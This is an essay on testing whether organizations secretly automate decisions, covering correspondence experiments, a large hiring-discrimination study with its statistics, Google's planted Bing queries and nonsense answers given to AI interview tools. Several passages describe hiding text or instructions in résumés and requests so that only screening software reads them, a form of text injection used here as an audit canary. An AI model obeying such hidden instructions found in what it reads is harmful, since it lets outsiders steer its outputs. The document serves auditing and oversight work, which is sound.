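# Testing organizations for hidden automated decisions by sending crafted requests

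## What test requests are and what they would have to detect

A test request is an application, inquiry, order or document that a tester writes to see how an organization responds. Social scientists have sent test requests to employers since the 1960s to measure discrimination, and companies have sent disguised customers into shops for even longer to check on their own staff. The same technique might also answer the newer question of whether a person or software is making an organization's decisions.

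The answer matters wherever a law or treaty contains a delegation limit, a rule that people, not AI, must make certain decisions. For example, an agreement might allow only people to refuse a small business a loan, and a bank might declare that its loan officers decide every case. Outsiders see only the refusals, and one that an officer considered for an hour can read exactly like one that software issued in a second. To check the bank's claim, outsiders can study the refusals as they come or send in their own applications.

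Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason for wanting delegation limits: economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human labor and judgment, and competition will push organizations to replace both, even if no AI system seeks power. They list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies, though mostly as a stopgap. They also expect that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it, which is why a bank's own declaration would not settle much. (*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios of this kind.)

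Some laws already come close to a delegation limit. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an 825 million euro fine on Uber to that article. According to *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 article by the compliance vendor Privacy Track, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. British law is looser since a 2025 reform, and generally allows employers to let software decide if they apply certain safeguards.

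### Drafting, recommending and deciding

Software can draft a letter or summarize a file for a person who then decides, recommend an outcome that a person signs, or decide without human review. A delegation limit would presumably allow the first and forbid the last. The second is harder to classify, because the person who signs may have spent an hour considering the decision or just clicked to approve it. Automated judgment here means a decision whose outcome software determines, whether or not a person formally signs it.

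Employers seem to misjudge whether their own hiring decisions are automated. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. Most of them described their screening tools as decision support, because hiring managers looked at a dashboard of scores and picked the candidates who went forward. The evidence indicated that the tools were often making the decisions in practice. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, gives the example of a manager whose tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates first, reviews some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked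 the button.

The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them, so these findings cannot give a rate for the whole economy. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

In the red, amber and green case, a single hiring round contains both real human decisions and rubber stamps. A tester who sends that employer only strong applications will find an attentive manager and may conclude that people make the decisions, even though most rejections are rubber-stamped. The test therefore has to include applications that will end up in the pile nobody reads.

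Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision counts as human if a person reviews it before it takes effect, has the authority to change it, understands the system's limitations and takes the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks do not qualify, and neither does having designed the system. An outsider can see almost none of this, because a rejection letter doesn't show what authority or training the reviewer had. An outsider can hope to observe only whether the outcome changes when the request contains something that an attentive person would notice.

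Under the same guidance, if a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and a machine applies the rule, a human made the decision. An instant, mechanical refusal therefore proves only that software is present.

Engineers have finer scales of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses five levels, from a user who directs every action to one who can only watch and press an emergency switch. At the fourth level, the user approves consequential actions, and the paper lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem there. These scales describe how a system is set up, but whether an approval was meaningful depends on what the approver did with that particular file.

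Detecting AI-written text does not show whether a person or software made the decision. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates how common AI-assisted text has become in job postings, consumer complaints, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. It fits statistical models to texts from 2021 (2019 for the UN) and uses them to track later samples of up to 2,000 texts per month (per quarter for the UN). This is a reasonable way to follow a trend in writing, but applied to a bank's refusals, it would flag a letter that an officer had a chatbot write after carefully considering the case. It would also miss an automated decision if the bank's software scored every applicant and sent out a template that a person typed ten years ago.

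### What a tester gains by sending something

Passive observation means inferring automation from what an organization already does, without sending it anything, using evidence such as writing style, the timing of replies or published statistics. Social scientists have long used this approach, which Webb, Campbell, Schwartz and Sechrest named "unobtrusive measures" in a 1966 book. It places no burden on the organization, can cover a very large number of decisions, and gives nobody a reason to behave differently.

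Researchers on discrimination also had passive methods but found them inadequate. According to Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, people do not answer surveys about their prejudices honestly, and statistical analyses of published wage data run into disputes about which variables belong in the model. Daniel therefore sent matched actors to English employers and landlords in a study published in 1968. In 1969, Jowell and Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with letters and so invented the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send written requests that differ at random in one feature and compare the responses. Their applicants had names such as John Robinson, Errol Gardiner and Santokh Singh, according to the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*. Employers would have noticed identical letters, so researchers using the method write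 in different styles and alternate the styles between the names.

Mystery shopping comes from business. A tester poses as an ordinary customer and records how an organization treats customers. Pinkerton's *Demystifying Mystery Shopping* (2014) dates the term to the 1940s and reports that the practice was first used to catch dishonest employees. It is relevant here because it checks a procedure. A shopper sent to open a bank account can record whether the clerk followed the required steps, whatever the bank decides.

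A study in which the decision-maker was known to be software shows the advantage of the experiment. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. At some cut-off scores, the share of applicants who passed differed between groups, but the differences were estimated imprecisely and could have come from either the model or the applicants' qualifications. The team then made eight versions of each application, changing only names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and gave them to eight models. The models rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions above the white ones. Qualifications could not explain these gaps, because they were the same in every version of an application.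 The US National Academies note that other variables often affect the outcome in experiments on discrimination, and that the design has to account for them.

A tester knows exactly what each request contains and can randomize its contents to rule out other explanations for the result. The tester can also create situations that ordinary traffic rarely produces. For example, a lender may go years without receiving an application that is excellent on every scored item but has an absurd covering letter, whereas a tester can send one at any time.

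A study of discrimination has an obvious feature to vary, the applicant's race or sex. A test for automation needs a request that people and software treat differently, and intuitive choices, such as sending the same CV twice to see whether the scores match, can fail. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) reported tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which identical CVs received different scores from the same algorithm. A tester who took inconsistency as a sign of a human reader would have wrongly concluded that people were scoring the CVs on both platforms. Any proposed sign of automation therefore needs to be tested first on known software and known people.

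A clean result also applies only to the feature the testers varied. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model that removes names before rating would pass a test based on names, even if other details in the file still revealed the applicant's group.

Unlike watching an organization, sending it test requests usually involves deceiving someone. Most test requests are covert tests, meaning that the recipient does not know at the time that the request is a test. In *Mystery Shoppers*, Douglas reports the objection that staff never gave informed consent. Most of the 85 shoppers in Douglas's survey saw no deception, reasoning that employers normally warn staff that shoppers may come. That defense works when the organization has agreed to the testing, but not when an outsider tests a foreign company without asking.

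Test requests also waste people's time. Somebody may spend half an hour on an applicant who does not exist, and declining interviews promptly, as Riach and Rich recommend, gives back only part of that time. In a test for automation, this burden falls unfairly on organizations whose people really do read the applications, while those that have handed everything to software barely notice it.

An organization that recognizes a test request can ruin the evidence by sending it to its most careful employee. Douglas describes staff playing "spot the mystery shopper". In the same survey, 89% of the shoppers said that staff had not challenged them, but this is weak evidence that they went unrecognized, since an employee who recognized a shopper would more likely follow the manual than say anything. Unusual requests are easier to recognize. The excellent application with the absurd letter is informative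 because nobody else sends one, but that also makes it stand out.

### How much a result should change one's mind

To compare the two methods with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of a bank's refusals are automated. An active test has a statistical power of 80%, meaning that it detects automation 80% of the time when it is present. Its false positive rate, the share of human-made responses that it wrongly marks as automated, is 0.1%. A passive classifier applied to the refusal letters has a higher power, 90%, but a false positive rate of 5%.

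Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged decision really is automated. Divide the probability of a correct flag by the probability of any flag:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 0.080 / 0.0809 ≈ 99%

For the passive classifier the same sum is 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.045), or about 67%. Counts may be easier to follow than fractions:

| Out of 10,000 refusals | Active test | Passive classifier |
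|---|---|---|
| Automated, flagged | 800 | 900 |
| Automated, missed | 200 | 100 |
| Human, wrongly flagged | 9 | 450 |
| Human, cleared | 8,991 | 8,550 |
| Chance of automation after a flag | 99% | 67% |
| Chance of automation after no flag | 2% | 1% |

The classifier catches more automation, but its flags are less reliable because the large majority of decisions are human and it wrongly flags 5% of them. The gap widens when automation is rarer. If only 1% of refusals are automated, a refusal flagged by the active test has an 89% chance of being automated, compared with 15% for one flagged by the classifier.

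Active tests don't always have a false positive rate as low as 0.1%, but some can be designed to achieve it through randomization. Suppose the tester draws a word at random from a list of a thousand, hides an instruction to use it where only software will read it, and counts a response as positive only if it contains that word. A person who never saw the instruction has no reason to favor the chosen word, so if their response contains just one word from the list, it will match about one time in a thousand, however they write. A classifier's false positive rate is instead estimated from the human texts its makers tested it on, so it may not apply to loan officers, who may write differently.

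Even with a false positive rate of 0.1% per response, testing 1,000 independent human decisions gives a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of making at least one false accusation. This probability is called the family-wise error rate. A treaty body that intended to accuse a government based on a single flag would need a stricter test or a second one.

A negative result lowers the chance of automation from 10% to about 2%, but only if the bank treats the test like any other application. If the bank recognizes every test request and passes it to a loan officer, automated and honest banks produce the same results, and the chance of automation stays at 10% no matter how many tests come back negative. If it recognizes half of them, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 6%. A flag is still nearly as strong evidence, putting the chance at about 98%, because recognition mostly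 hides automation and does not make human decisions look automated.

The passive classifier is less exposed to this trick because it examines ordinary refusals, so the bank would have to disguise all of them instead of a select few. The classifier can therefore be used first, to decide where to send test requests. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, flags from both would raise the original 10% to more than 99.9%.

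## 83,000 fictitious job applications to large US employers

Most correspondence experiments measure discrimination across a whole labor market and can't identify which employers are responsible. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. According to *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, equivalent résumés received 50% more callbacks under names like Emily and Greg than under names like Lakisha and Jamal.

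Enforcing a delegation limit is harder, because the enforcer needs to know which bank or ministry broke it. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 companies, enough to draw some conclusions about discrimination at individual companies.

### How the experiment worked

The team started from the Fortune 500 and kept the companies that posted enough entry-level jobs around the country, on websites the researchers could apply through. They planned to send eight applications to each of 125 vacancies per company, or 1,000 applications in total per company. Each vacancy was to be in a different county, so that no single branch or manager could determine a company's result. Some vacancies closed early and the pandemic interrupted the work, so the team ended up sending 83,643 applications to about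 11,100 jobs between October 2019 and April 2021.

The team sent the applications in four pairs, usually a day or two apart to avoid detection. In each pair, they randomly gave one applicant a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with that name are of that race. The team also randomized sex, age, schools, past jobs, résumé layouts and, for some applicants, pronouns and membership of LGBTQ, political or academic clubs. If an employer required a personality test, the team gave random answers that were good enough to pass. No two applicants to the same company shared a name, phone number or email address.

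The researchers then recorded whether the company tried to reach the applicant by voicemail, email or text within 30 days. Companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

The racial gap varied widely across companies. Its standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favored men and others favored women, so the average gender gap was close to zero and did not show how much companies differed (the standard deviation was 2.7 points).

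### From noisy gaps to named companies

The first step is to work out how uncertain each company's gap is. For every job, the researchers subtracted the Black contact rate from the white one, and averaged these differences over the company's jobs. If the company has J jobs, the squared standard error of that average is

s² = (sum of squared deviations of the job gaps from their average) / (J × (J − 1))

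Among the companies the team eventually singled out, the standard errors of the gaps ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points, which is large compared with the typical gap of about 2 points. With a standard error of 2 points, a company that treated everyone equally would still show a gap of 2 points or more against Black applicants about one time in six.

Noise also makes companies look more different from each other than they are. The team corrected for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the raw gaps. The 1.9-point standard deviation is the square root of the result.

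The second step is shrinkage, which pulls each company's raw gap toward the average, and pulls harder when the raw gap is noisier. In its simplest form:

adjusted gap = w × raw gap + (1 − w) × average gap, where w = θ / (θ + s²)

Here θ is the variance of the true gaps between companies, about 1.85² or 3.4. One apparel chain had a raw gap of 7.3 points and a standard error of 2.5, so w is about 0.35 and the adjusted gap is about 3.9 points. The team preferred a version that estimates the whole distribution of gaps. Because that distribution has a long tail of heavy discriminators, this version shrinks extreme values less and gives the chain an adjusted gap of 4.5 points. Such estimates, made from only the first three waves of applications, had a correlation of 0.7 with the companies' underlying gaps in the last two waves, so the differences between companies were fairly stable.

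An adjusted gap is a best guess of how much a company discriminates, but some companies with sizable adjusted gaps may not discriminate at all. The third step therefore controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. Each company gets a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the company treated both groups equally. Thirty-one companies had p-values below 0.05, when luck alone would have produced about five. If the team accuses every company with a p-value up to some cutoff p, then

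false discovery rate = p × π₀ / (share of companies at or below the cutoff)

where π₀ is the share of companies that don't discriminate. Nobody knows π₀, but there is a neat way to put a ceiling on it. The p-values of fair companies spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 45% of them should lie above 0.55. The published figures imply that 19 companies were above 0.55, so there were at most about 19 / 0.45 ≈ 42 fair companies, or 39% of the 108.

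The 23rd company on the list had a p-value of 0.0257, which gives 0.0257 × 0.39 / (23/108) ≈ 0.047. If the researchers accused all 23 companies, they should therefore expect to be wrong about roughly one. These 23 companies accounted for about 37% of the contacts lost to discrimination.

This is a looser standard than controlling the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false accusation. The simplest way to hold that chance to 5% is to divide 0.05 by 108 and require a p-value below the result, about 0.0005. Only two of the 23 companies clearly pass, and a third is borderline. An inspectorate choosing whom to visit could use the full list of 23, since a visit to an innocent company does limited damage, but I would want the shorter list before accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

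The 2022 paper withheld the companies' names. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) published them and graded 97 companies. It dropped eleven companies that had contacted fewer than 3% of applicants or had fewer than 40 sampled jobs. It also switched from percentage-point gaps to proportional ones, because a company that rarely calls anyone can't have a large percentage-point gap.

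To set the grades, the researchers compared every pair of companies and aimed to rank one below the other only if the probability that it discriminated more was at least 80%. This produced three grades, with an expected 3.9% of pairs in the wrong order. The two companies with the worst grade had an average gap of 24%, compared with 3% for the best grade. When the researchers also used each company's industry, nine companies got the worst grade and the expected share of misordered pairs rose to 5.6%.

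WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*, republished from The New York Times, reported that AutoNation contacted presumed white applicants 43% more often and Genuine Parts 33% more often. These look like raw gaps. If so, the 24% average for the worst grade is probably closer to the truth. Genuine Parts said it is always evaluating its practices, and AutoNation did not comment. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law said it could not base an investigation on an academic study.

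### How many requests one organization would take

A standard formula gives the number of applications needed in each of two groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the baseline contact rate and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a false positive rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to a statistical power of 80%. With the experiment's baseline of about 25%, the numbers are:

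| Difference to detect | Applications per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7,350 | 14,700 |
| 5 points | 1,176 | 2,352 |
| 10 points | 294 | 588 |
| 50 points | 12 | 24 |

The number of applications needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap five times as large takes one twenty-fifth as many. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would replace 1.96 with 3.29 and more than double every figure.

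Sending both versions of an application to the same vacancy reduces the number needed, because differences between vacancies cancel out. If 1,000 applications to a company give a standard error of 2 points, reliably detecting a 2-point gap there would take about 7,800 applications, roughly half what the formula gives. At eight applications per vacancy, that is still almost 1,000 vacancies, and few ministries advertise that many comparable jobs.

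A verifier testing one ministry or firm therefore can't rely on subtle differences in how people and software respond. The request has to contain something that changes the response by tens of points, such as text that only software reads. With a 50-point effect, a couple of dozen requests might be enough, although the formula is only a rough guide for samples that small.

Kline and colleagues could estimate the average gap, the spread between companies and the share of fair companies because they had tested 108 companies. A verifier with results from only one ministry has no group average to shrink them toward, and would have to take the base rate of automation from another source. It would be better to test many similar organizations at once, even if only one is under suspicion.

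### What the responses do not reveal

The experiment shows that some companies respond differently to Black and white names, but not whether a manager, a written rule or a model is responsible. Of the 108 companies, 83 used an outside provider's online application system, and some of these systems screen candidates automatically. Kline and colleagues found that gaps differed little between providers and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. They put the providers' share of the variation at 0.1%, but this seems to be an arithmetic error, because the standard deviations in their table, 0.59 and 1.85 points, give about 10%. Even a share of zero would not rule out software, since companies can set up the same system differently or build their own.

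The companies' racial gaps varied little from state to state. Automation could explain that uniformity, but a central policy that people apply would produce the same pattern. At Sysco, a food distributor that showed no racial bias, a central recruitment team reviews the résumés and decides whom to call, according to WRAL TechWire. More generally, companies whose calls came from fewer phone numbers had smaller gaps.

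The voicemails contained better clues. Local managers often sounded frantic and asked whether the applicant could start the next day, so a person had evidently placed the call, but that person might have been working from a list that software had drawn up.

A company's average also doesn't show which of its offices are responsible. If the average gap is Δ and the variance of the gaps across jobs is σ², the share of jobs that discriminate must be at least Δ² / (Δ² + σ²). This minimum is 7% for the whole experiment and 20% for the 23 accused companies, though the true shares could be much higher. A test for automation would have the same problem, because a positive result for a ministry could come from one heavily automated department.

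Sometimes the person or system responding doesn't belong to the organization. Cowgill and Perkowski (2024), in *Delegation in Hiring*, cite a survey in which 40% of US firms had handed all or part of their hiring to outside recruiters. To study how such recruiters decide, they hired 54 of them to judge 16 invented applicants each for a software engineering job. As usual, they randomized the applicants' race, sex, university and previous employer, but they also randomized the race, sex and university of the hiring manager the recruiter was working for. For each applicant, the recruiter decided whether to call back and estimated the chances that the applicant would accept an interview, pass it and take the job.

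The recruiters' decisions depended about two-thirds on what they expected the employer to do and one-third on what they expected the applicant to do. A low callback rate for a group may therefore partly reflect recruiters' guesses that its members would turn the job down, rather than the employer's preferences.

Recruiters also seem to choose differently from the managers they work for. An elite university degree raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 14 points, even though the recruiters did not think these applicants were more likely to be hired. When Cowgill and Perkowski surveyed about 250 software managers, an elite degree raised the managers' willingness to interview by 5 points, compared with 21 for recruiters in the same analysis. The managers were answering hypothetical questions, so this is only suggestive. Recruiters may favor elite degrees because they want to impress their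 clients with prestigious candidates.

The same thing could happen with automation. A ministry that outsources its screening may believe that people are deciding when the contractor is using software. A test that detected the software would still have found a breach of a delegation limit, but inspectors who interviewed only the ministry's staff would miss it.

### Objections to the method

Some critics object that a name like Lakisha may suggest a poor family as well as a Black one, so the experiment may partly measure class prejudice. Kline and colleagues compared first names of the same race and sex and found no significant differences in how employers responded to them. The 24% contact rate, nearly three times the rate in the 2004 study, suggests that employers found the applicants believable.

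Invented applicants can't take a job, so the experiment stops at the employer's first contact. Cowgill and Perkowski note the long-standing criticism that a gap in callbacks may not lead to a gap in hiring. Kline and colleagues respond that callback gaps predicted later hiring decisions in some research, but they concede that their method can miss bias that appears only at later stages. This matters a great deal for a delegation limit if software does the first screening and people make the final choice, or the reverse.

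The study wasted some of employers' time, because companies left messages for, or wrote to, about 20,000 people who did not exist. That is fewer than two wasted contacts for each of the 11,100 jobs, which seems a small burden for evidence about companies that employ some 15 million people. Sending 14,700 applications to a single firm would be harder to defend.

Finally, the vacancies were atypical because they were entry-level jobs at very large companies whose websites made it easy to apply. Lincoln Quillian, a sociologist who analyzes such studies, told the Times that large companies tend to discriminate less, so the experiment may understate discrimination in the labor market as a whole. This matters less for the findings about individual companies, though those findings also cover only entry-level hiring.

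### Employers' defenses against fake applicants

The experiment ended in 2021, and employers have since become much more wary of fake applicants. Gartner (2025), a research firm, reported that recruiters worry about fraud and projected that one in four applicants could be fake by 2028, a figure Deloitte and AARP have repeated. In a survey by Equifax (2026), which sells verification services, 73% of HR professionals said they encountered fabricated information from candidates, but only 24% felt very confident of detecting it.

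These figures are about fraud, so they are only indirect evidence of whether employers now block correspondence experiments. Kline and colleagues found more direct evidence when new technological barriers on some companies' job sites forced them to leave those companies out of later waves.

A filter that silently discards suspicious applications would be hard to notice, because the tester would see only a lack of replies. If it removed half of the invented applications regardless of name, contact rates of 25% and 23% would fall to 12.5% and 11.5%, and the tester would need about 17,000 applications per group instead of 7,350 to detect the difference.

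Identity checks would be a bigger obstacle. An employer that checked identity documents before accepting an application would shut out invented applicants completely. Testers would then have to recruit real people to apply under their own names, and could no longer assign names at random. Deloitte reports that some organizations, including Google, are considering a return to in-person interviews, but these come too late to affect a study that records only the first contact.

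## Job applications and orders that software and people handle differently

An applicant can put text in a résumé file that software extracts but people never see. Testing a single employer or ministry requires a large effect on responses, which such text might produce.

In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring*, Rock outlines a correspondence experiment. Rock's team at the Wharton School would apply to thousands of jobs and embed the employer's job posting in half of the résumés, where screening software can read it but human evaluators can't. Software that scores résumés by how closely they match the posting should then score that half higher. The team would also vary the applicants' race and gender to find out whether the software affects some groups differently.

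Rock does not seem to have published any results. Wharton's Mack Institute still lists *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring* as a funded research proposal, so it does not yet provide evidence about employers.

### What a higher response rate would show

Because the team picks the treated résumés at random, the two halves should be alike except for the hidden posting. A recruiter who looks only at the page can't favor either half. If employers contact the treated applicants more often than chance can explain, software that read the hidden text must have affected some of the selections.

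A higher response rate would not show that the software made the decision, because the software might only have moved a résumé to the top of a list from which a recruiter then chose carefully. A trial by Jabarian and Henkel shows how much software can affect a process that people control. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison covered 53,660 job applications, randomly assigned to an interview with either an AI voice system or a person. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, even though people made every hiring decision. A positive result from Rock's design would therefore refute an employer's claim that software played no part in selection, but not a claim that people made the final decision.

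Testing whether the hidden text's effect differs by race or gender would require a much larger sample. For example, detecting that the text helps white applicants 5 points more than Black applicants would take about four times as many applications as detecting a 5-point effect overall.

### What the average effect means

Suppose that software which rewards the hidden text screens a share s of the applications, and that the text raises the response rate there by d percentage points. It does nothing for the other applications, so

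average effect = s × d + (1 − s) × 0 = s × d

An average effect of 1.8 points could mean that software screens 90% of applications and the text adds 2 points there, or that software screens 6% and the text adds 30 points. The experiment alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. It shows only that software screened at least 1.8% of the applications, since the text can't add more than 100 points.

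An average effect of 1.8 points would also take about 18,000 applications to detect reliably, if employers normally contact 25% of applicants.

Researchers can separate the two numbers when they can see who was exposed to the software. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied freelancers who gained access to an AI tool that wrote their cover letters. Access raised callbacks by 0.38 points on average, while using the tool raised them by an estimated 3.22 points. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that access led about 12% of the freelancers to use the tool. The platform recorded who used it, but an outside tester doesn't know which employers run screening software.

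The tester could measure d separately by buying several common screening products and running résumés through them with and without the job posting hidden in the text. If the hidden posting raised the pass rate by 20 points in these trials, an average effect of 2 points in the field would suggest that software screened about 10% of applications. This estimate would depend on the employers using similar products and cut-offs. The tester should use middling candidates, because the hidden posting doesn't help a résumé that would pass anyway or one that a fixed requirement rules out.

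Estimates of s from other sources may be too high for this purpose. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to screen applicants, but some of those systems may only check whether an applicant has a work permit. Hidden text in a résumé would not affect them.

For *Essential Work*, Upturn's researchers looked for screening software by sending one application to each of 15 large employers of hourly workers in 2020 and 2021, recording every step and capturing the web traffic in both directions. They used an author's legal name and, where an employer asked, a Social Security number, so an identity check would not have stopped them. The traffic can show that an application passed through a particular company's assessment, but not what the employer did with the score. Rock's design measures an effect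 on the outcome but doesn't identify the software. A tester could combine the two methods by using the traffic to group employers by software, then comparing the effect of the hidden text between groups.

### How hidden text can mislead a tester

The program that extracts text from a résumé may drop invisible text. In that case d is zero, and a fully automated employer looks the same as one where people read everything. Testing known software would show how often this happens.

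Other programs may penalize hidden text as cheating. Suppose the normal contact rate is 25%. Software that receives 30% of the applications raises that rate by 10 points when a résumé contains the hidden posting, and filters that receive another 10% reject every résumé with hidden text, which lowers the rate by 25 points. The average effect is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 points, so the experiment would find almost no effect even though software affected 40% of the applications. As with the gender gaps in the 83,000-application experiment, the solution is to send each employer enough applications to measure how much the effect varies between employers.

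Testers could also send a third version of the résumé, with hidden text unrelated to the job. Comparing it with the version that has no hidden text would measure the penalty for hiding something, and comparing it with the version that hides the job posting would measure the reward for matching.

Recruiters can also find the text if their system displays the extracted words. They will see an entire job posting pasted into the résumé and will probably reject the applicant for it. These rejections could hide real automation, or a tester could mistake them for the work of a filter.

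A recruiter might also search an applicant database for "forklift license" and find the treated résumé only because the hidden posting contains those words. The treated half would do better, even though a person chose the search term and read the results. Few delegation limits would forbid this kind of search.

When both versions of a résumé go to the same vacancy, they can compete with each other. If an employer calls the ten highest-ranked applicants, the résumé with hidden text may push the one without it out of the top ten, which exaggerates the effect of the text. Sending only one version to each vacancy avoids this but makes the estimate less precise, because the two versions can no longer be compared within the same vacancy.

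Alternatively, a tester can vary something visible that software and people judge differently. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) isolated AI screeners' preference for AI-written text using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. It varied whether a person or a language model wrote the opening summary and kept the facts in the rest of the résumé the same. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that the preference depends on which model wrote the application, not on the candidate's quality. A tester could send summaries by several models and see whether an employer consistently favors one.

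Parsers won't drop an ordinary AI-written résumé summary, and filters won't flag it as a trick. But recruiters read it too, and they may like or dislike AI prose for their own reasons. The tester would have to measure recruiters' preferences first, and a false positive would be much harder to rule out than with text that people can't see.

### Google's planted queries

In 2010, Google engineers used a planted signal to test whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was using Google's results. Their suspicion came from passive observation. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* reports that around May 2010, they noticed that Bing returned the same Wikipedia page for "torsoraphy" that Google showed after correcting the word to "tarsorrhaphy", an eyelid operation, even though Bing had not corrected the spelling. In October, the two engines' top ten results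 began to overlap more across a wide range of searches.

One innocent explanation for the October pattern is that the results of two search engines may become more similar as both improve. In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi wrote that Bing had released large improvements that month.

Google wrote code that forced a chosen page to the top of its results for each of about 100 queries that almost nobody would type. A search for "hiybbprqag", for example, returned a page about seating at a Los Angeles theater, although the query did not appear on the page or in any link to it. CBS News' *"Hiybbprqag?" How Google Tripped Up Microsoft* quotes a post in which Google's Amit Singhal compared these results to marked bills in a bank.

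About 20 engineers took home laptops with Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, the Bing toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature switched on. From December 17 they searched Google for the planted queries and clicked the planted results. By December 31 some of the same pages were appearing on Bing. Google counted between seven and nine successes, depending on when it checked.

A handful of matches was strong evidence because coincidence was very unlikely to produce even one, although some critics thought there were too few. The low success rate mainly affected how many queries Google needed. If each query had an independent 7% chance of success, ten would have produced at least one match only about half the time, while 100 would have done so 99.9% of the time.

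Microsoft objected to the word "copying" more than to the facts. Mehdi wrote, "We do not copy results from any of our competitors." Bing used anonymous data on what consenting users clicked, as one of more than a thousand inputs, and Mehdi called Google's test a "honeypot" attack and a form of click fraud. Cutts, in *My thoughts on this week's debate*, replied for Google that the experiment had proved that clicks on Google affected Bing's rankings, but conceded that only Microsoft could say how much. Google had used rare queries because they were the easiest to test. Bing had little other data for such queries, so a few clicks could determine the result, and the test could not measure how much clicks mattered in ordinary searches.

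The test also did not show whether Bing was singling out Google or learning from clicks on any website. Cutts pointed to a Microsoft research paper that describes deliberately extracting about three million spelling corrections from search engines' web addresses. The paper is suggestive, but it concerns research and not necessarily Bing. A commenter on the post proposed the missing control, which was to invent another word, put it on an unrelated website with a link to some other page, click the link, and see whether Bing picked up that association too. If it did, Bing was probably learning from clicks in general.

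### German answers in an English interview

To test two AI tools that score job interviews, the journalist Hilke Schellmann gave them nonsense answers in 2021. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* describes how Schellmann and colleagues posted a fake office administrator job on both platforms, and Schellmann applied. On Curious Thing, which interviews candidates by phone, ordinary answers in English scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competence. Schellmann then answered every question by reading the Wikipedia entry on psychometrics aloud in German. The tool gave these answers 6 out of 9, and did so again when Schellmann repeated the interview.

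On the other tool, MyInterview, the German reading scored a 73% match with the job and ranked in the top half of the applicants the journalists had recruited. The software had transcribed the German as meaningless English, including the phrase "material nematode adapt". A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had judged personality from the voice, not the words. Curious Thing's cofounder said nobody had tested its system in German before and called the result valuable. The makers had previously told Schellmann that the tools would give an error message if they could not decipher speech, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI*.

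The journalists ran both platforms as the employer, so they knew that software was producing the scores. Their results show that these tools accepted answers that any attentive English-speaking interviewer would reject, but not whether real employers relied on the scores. The maker of a third tool, Retorio, told the magazine that its product was an assistant and "not an automatic filter".

A verifier could use this trick on an employer by submitting the German interview for a real vacancy. An invitation to the next round would be good evidence that nobody had listened to the recording or read the transcript. A rejection would mean little, because the employer might automatically reject everyone who scored below 7. Today's speech software would probably recognize German, so verifiers would have to keep finding new weaknesses as vendors fix the old ones.

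### Identical grocery baskets

None of these methods works on prices, because a customer can't tell from a price how the seller set it. The US consumer organization Consumer Reports and the advocacy groups Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union instead had many people place the same order at the same time. They tested Instacart, a grocery delivery platform that had bought Eversight in 2022 for its price-testing software.

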